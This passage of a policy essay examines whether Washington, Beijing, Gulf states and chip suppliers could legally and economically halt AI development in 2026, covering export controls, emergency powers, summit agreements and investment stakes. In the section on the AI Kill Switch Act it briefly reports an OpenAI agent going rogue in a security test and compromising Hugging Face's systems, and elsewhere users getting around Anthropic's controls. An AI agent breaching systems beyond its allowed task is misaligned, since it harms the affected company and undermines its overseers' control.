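So the American government can act against a leading AI company within a day, and against its own stated policy. That departure from policy would worry a rival that wanted to rely on an American halt. The letter also dealt only with access to finished models and did not require Anthropic to stop training the next one.

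### American powers and their limits

| Means | How it could slow AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Cut off foreign users, foreign staff and foreign buyers of chips | Americans can carry on at home |
| Emergency economic powers | Block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Needs a declared emergency; exempts "informational materials" |
| Defense Production Act | Ration chips or cloud capacity; demand reports on training | The purpose must be national defence |
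| Federal contracts | Stop buying from a developer, or bar its products from military supply chains | Developers earn most of their money elsewhere |
| Federal land and permits | Withhold sites and environmental approvals | Most sites are on private land, under state and local permits |

The June letter relied on export controls. These require a licence to send certain technology abroad, or to release it to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department had regularly used private letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

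Answering a user's question probably doesn't count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees the model's answer but not its weights or code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the rules don't treat showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer could recover some of the source code from it.

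According to the essay, the government's case is much stronger for people who handle a model's weights directly. If so, the part of the letter most likely to survive in court was the one that locked out Anthropic's foreign employees. American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so excluding them could slow a laboratory's work more than losing some customers would. But it would be an odd kind of halt, because American citizens could keep working and the excluded researchers might join a foreign competitor.

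The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given the department a better tool by adding the weights of advanced models to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 as a burden on innovation.

American courts would be slower to intervene over export controls than they were over the Gulf drilling moratorium. The judge in that case could ask whether officials had weighed the alternatives, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that allows such a review. A challenger therefore has to show that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the June letter on 23 June, arguing among other things that a model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from emergency sanctions.

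The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency sanctions law, looks like a weaker basis for a halt. In some ways it reaches further than export controls, since it covers property in which a foreigner has any interest. The Treasury has used it to restrict cloud services to Russia. But its exemption for informational materials could cover much of what a model produces. The Supreme Court also ruled in February 2026 that the act did not let the president impose tariffs, which suggests the justices will not read large economic powers into its general wording.

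President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to demand reports and test results from developers, as the Mercatus Center notes. The act also lets a president allocate materials and facilities for national defence, so it could in principle move chips from training to military use. But before rationing a material across the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, a requirement that fits poorly with a halt meant to leave chips idle. The act has mostly been used to increase production, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms.

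In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because Congress had not given him that power, and the case remains the classic limit on presidential action of this kind. A president who ordered laboratories to stop training would also face the question of whether Congress had authorized the order. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full system for licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

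Two members of the House, one from each party, proposed part of such legislation in July 2026, days after OpenAI said that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Their AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a model took a risky action that its developer hadn't intended, according to Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that such proposals leave it unclear who decides, what exactly would be shut down, and when a shutdown is justified. The bill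 is also aimed at models that misbehave, so a government that feared a model nobody had trained yet would need other means of stopping it.

The president has less power over the buildout itself, whether to slow it or to protect it. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a 2025 order offers federal land and faster permits to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. A later president could withdraw those offers, but most developers would still have their private sites. A president who wanted to protect the buildout couldn't simply cancel New York's moratorium or Texas's audit, because presidents generally can't override state laws by decree, as the Institute for Law & AI explains.

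### What Beijing can order

China's leaders have fewer legal obstacles and a longer record of hurting their own technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, which would have been the largest in the world, two days before trading was to begin. In July 2021 Beijing barred companies from making a profit from tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of the value of a large listed industry within days. The same month the games regulator stopped approving new titles for about nine months. Tencent, which earned much of its money from games, is now one of China's main AI developers.

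| Case | Did activity stop? | How fast? | Who was exempt? | How long did it hold? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Public use did | The same day | Named organisations, after two weeks | Several weeks | Commerce Department exemptions |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | General release only | Before launch | A small group of partners | About 12 days | Government approval |
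| Chinese tutoring, 2021 | Openly run companies did; much of it went private | Months | Non-academic subjects | Still in force, laxly enforced | Nothing officially |
| Chinese video games, 2021–22 | New titles only | At once | Games with approval | About nine months | The regulator resumed approvals |

The leadership disliked or distrusted both of these industries. The tutoring ban is the more useful comparison for AI, because it mostly removed the visible companies while families kept paying teachers in private. Beijing has never imposed anything comparable on chips or computing, which it wants.

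It does have means of control over AI companies, and most of them are stronger than their American equivalents:

- **Release.** Since August 2023 companies have had to register generative AI services, and in most cases pass a security assessment, before offering them to the public. The rules exempt research and internal use, so a company may train what it likes.
- **Chips and projects.** The planning agency and the ministries can refuse a data centre approval or simply tell companies what to buy.
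- **Power.** State-owned companies run the grid.
- **Finance.** State banks and state funds supply much of the money for chip factories.
- **The party.** Communist Party committees sit inside private companies, the state owns a 1 per cent share with a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, and officials can stop executives and researchers from leaving the country.

Beijing has already limited its own developers' compute. In 2025 officials told large technology companies not to buy some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell them, and told state-funded data centres in the early stages of construction to remove foreign chips. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should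 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The aim was to help Chinese chipmakers, not safety. Even so, competing companies gave up computing power they wanted because officials asked, which no American administration has got its own companies to do.

Some Chinese developers kept access to Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres in Southeast Asia and training there. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If Beijing ever ordered a halt, developers could get around it in the same way, and Beijing has less power than Washington over data centres in Malaysia.

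Local evasion may be less of a problem for a halt to frontier training than it was for the bitcoin ban. China has perhaps a dozen serious developers, mostly in a few large cities, and the central government could deal with them directly instead of going through the provinces. It would have more trouble with data centres, because local governments have paid for so many of them, and with models whose weights are already public, including many from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

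### What the United States would lose

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment of about $600 billion in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of GDP and a tenth of all business fixed investment. If the government stopped all of it for a year, the direct loss of output would be at most about 2 per cent, close to the fall in American GDP in 2020. The actual loss would be smaller because the country imports many of the chips and servers, so Taiwan would bear part of it. The indirect loss could be larger, because a handful of technology companies have produced most of the stock market's gains and wealthy shareholders account for an outsized share of consumer spending.

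Six large cloud companies have made nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments, much of it for AI, and about $1.5 trillion more in lease commitments, according to a *Financial Times* count cited by Axios. Together, these equal about five years of AI investment at the 2026 rate. A halt by government order might release some buyers from their contracts, but then chipmakers, landlords and lenders would bear the loss. Lobbying against a long halt would therefore extend well beyond the AI companies.

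The federal government also has a direct interest in the buildout. It took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, in return for grants that Congress had mostly already approved, and it has claimed a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China. The armed forces use commercial models, and OpenAI has a contract to provide its models on classified systems. Military use would be the hardest to stop, since officials could secretly exempt military systems and keep them running.

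Public opinion, by contrast, is a reason to slow the buildout. In a Pew poll that Axios reports, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In another poll, only 27 per cent of voters would support a data centre in their community, fewer than would support a nuclear power plant. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had boasted of a $20 billion Amazon plan for his state, but in 2026 he imposed strict new conditions on data-centre developers while his Republican opponent campaigned to halt data-centre development. A president who paused AI training but left the data centres running would satisfy few of these voters.

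### What China would lose

China has less money at risk than the United States. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, one of the largest such plans by a Chinese company. That is less than a tenth of what Goldman expects American companies to invest in a single year. China's growth also depends much less on AI spending, so on economic grounds alone a halt should be easier for Beijing than for Washington.

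But the Chinese state put in more of the money itself, for purposes that a halt would defeat. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. Investigators detained several of its managers for corruption in 2022. In 2024 the government set up a third phase of 344 billion yuan, as much as the first two combined. This is an example of a soft budget constraint, although officials would say, with some justification, that American export controls had made the fund more necessary.

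China aims to make chips that no foreign government can withhold. Bessent has an interest in saying the Chinese are "probably many years behind", but few analysts would dispute that they are behind. A halt on AI training would do little to hinder China's aim if its chipmakers could keep learning to make better chips. A halt on chip production would hinder it more, and the draft treaties include controls on both.

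Provinces and cities also have a stake in the buildout, because local officials win promotion partly through growth. Nearly all of them have wanted a computing hub. Many of the resulting data centres stood largely empty, and the planning agency looked for ways to sell their unused capacity. The most notorious failure was the Hongxin chip factory in Wuhan, which was to cost more than 100 billion yuan and collapsed in 2020 without making a chip. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Beijing might even welcome a moratorium on new data centres as a way to stop this waste, but it would not slow DeepSeek.

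### What the leaders did in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks just before the September summit in Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

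The two governments used different names even for their dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to AI, and said that both sides had agreed on the new term. The Chinese government's text called it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text scheduled the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the Chinese text "in" November.

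It isn't clear whether the dialogue has met since. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still due as of 17 November, and that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had told an audience in New York that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share ways of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government's account of what the two presidents discussed at that meeting mentions a separate session of experts.

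Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said these included a rule that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would go beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military operations. On the same day, Trump told the other leaders present that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

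Xi speaks more warmly of restraint than Trump does, but he has given up nothing for it so far. One would also expect such language from the side that is behind, since a slowdown at the frontier would hurt the leader more. Chinese domestic policy is a better test. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. But a general AI law appeared on the cabinet's legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 and then dropped off, while the government continued with narrower rules on content and registration. It would be a real change if the new standards covered training inside companies, which the 2023 rules do not cover.

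### Owners and suppliers

In the Gulf monarchies, the people who would order a halt also own the industry. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both G42, the company behind the country's largest AI campus, and MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in several American developers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the kingdom's AI company.

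Saudi Arabia has experience cutting back an industry it depends on. In July 2023 it cut oil output by a million barrels a day, about a tenth of its total, and kept the cut in place until 2025. When Russia refused to share in cuts in March 2020, Saudi Arabia raised production and drove the price down until Russia returned to negotiations a month later. This is much like the threat to restart that sustains Gan's AI pause. Cutting oil output raises the price of the oil still being sold and leaves the rest in the ground for later, but shutting down a data centre brings neither benefit.

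The Gulf states also can't decide alone. They need licences from Washington to import their American chips, so Washington could end their buildout more easily than its own. Their promise to stop would add little unless Washington had stopped as well, but their refusal would matter a good deal, because the region is an obvious place for displaced American projects to go.

The Netherlands and Taiwan train few frontier models, but they have power over other countries' buildouts because hardly anyone else can train such models for long without them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch government, largely at American urging, has never let ASML sell its best machines to China, and it later restricted older machines too. TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in late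 2024, after an American order.

A supplier's halt would work slowly, because installed chips would keep running and existing factories would keep producing for as long as they had spare parts and engineers. A halt might also bring retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of the company's chips, European carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and the Dutch suspended the order after about seven weeks.

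Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle slow every country's buildout, but both have aimed their restrictions at China, and neither seems likely to cut off the United States. Taiwan depends on American support for its defence, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. If the US government wanted to slow its own buildout, the two could help make that decision last, because a later president could reopen an American data centre more quickly than TSMC could rebuild a closed production line.

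### The case that neither power could stop

Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, argues against the most modest kind of pause, a conditional slowdown at the frontier that a few countries verify. He argues that states associate AI with survival and don't trust one another enough to slow down without proof. When Washington restricted chip exports, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making advanced phone chips for Huawei within a year. When Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, rival systems had the same weakness.

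The chip example shows that one country cannot easily stop another, but it doesn't show that a country cannot stop itself. China's refusal of Nvidia chips suggests that it can slow its own developers for a purpose it cares about. The June letter also fits this side's argument poorly. It may have been pointless, since other models shared the flaw, but the company obeyed within hours.

Amir's argument about trust is stronger. He proposes limits that each side would want whatever the other did, such as human control of lethal force and a crisis hotline, and the two governments have since agreed to something like both. Those agreements required almost no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of whether either government would accept a loss. The United States was also tightening its chip restrictions the same week as the second agreement.

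### The case that either could, if frightened enough

Others think the obstacle is motive. The AI Futures Project holds that the American government could already make its companies slow down, and the June letter supports it on the narrow question of whether they would obey. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) argues more cautiously that a joint slowdown is unlikely but should not be ruled out. Even company leaders have shown some fear. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Amodei in slowing his company's development, according to ABC News. Governments closed much of the world economy in two weeks in 2020, and AI investment is a small fraction of what they closed.

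Governments' reactions in 2026 did not closely track the danger. A report that users could get around Anthropic's controls led to an order within days of the models' release, while a break-in by an OpenAI agent a month later led to a bill. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over its label as a supply-chain risk, and Just Security noted that some observers suspected the administration of singling the company out. If they were right, the June letter shows what Washington will do to a company it dislikes, but a government alarmed by AI would also have to act against companies it likes.

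Fear can also make a government build faster. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using. An official who believes that will respond to a Chinese AI disaster by speeding up. A disaster is most likely to produce an American halt if an American model causes it at home. Beijing would then have to decide whether to join the halt or use the time to catch up.
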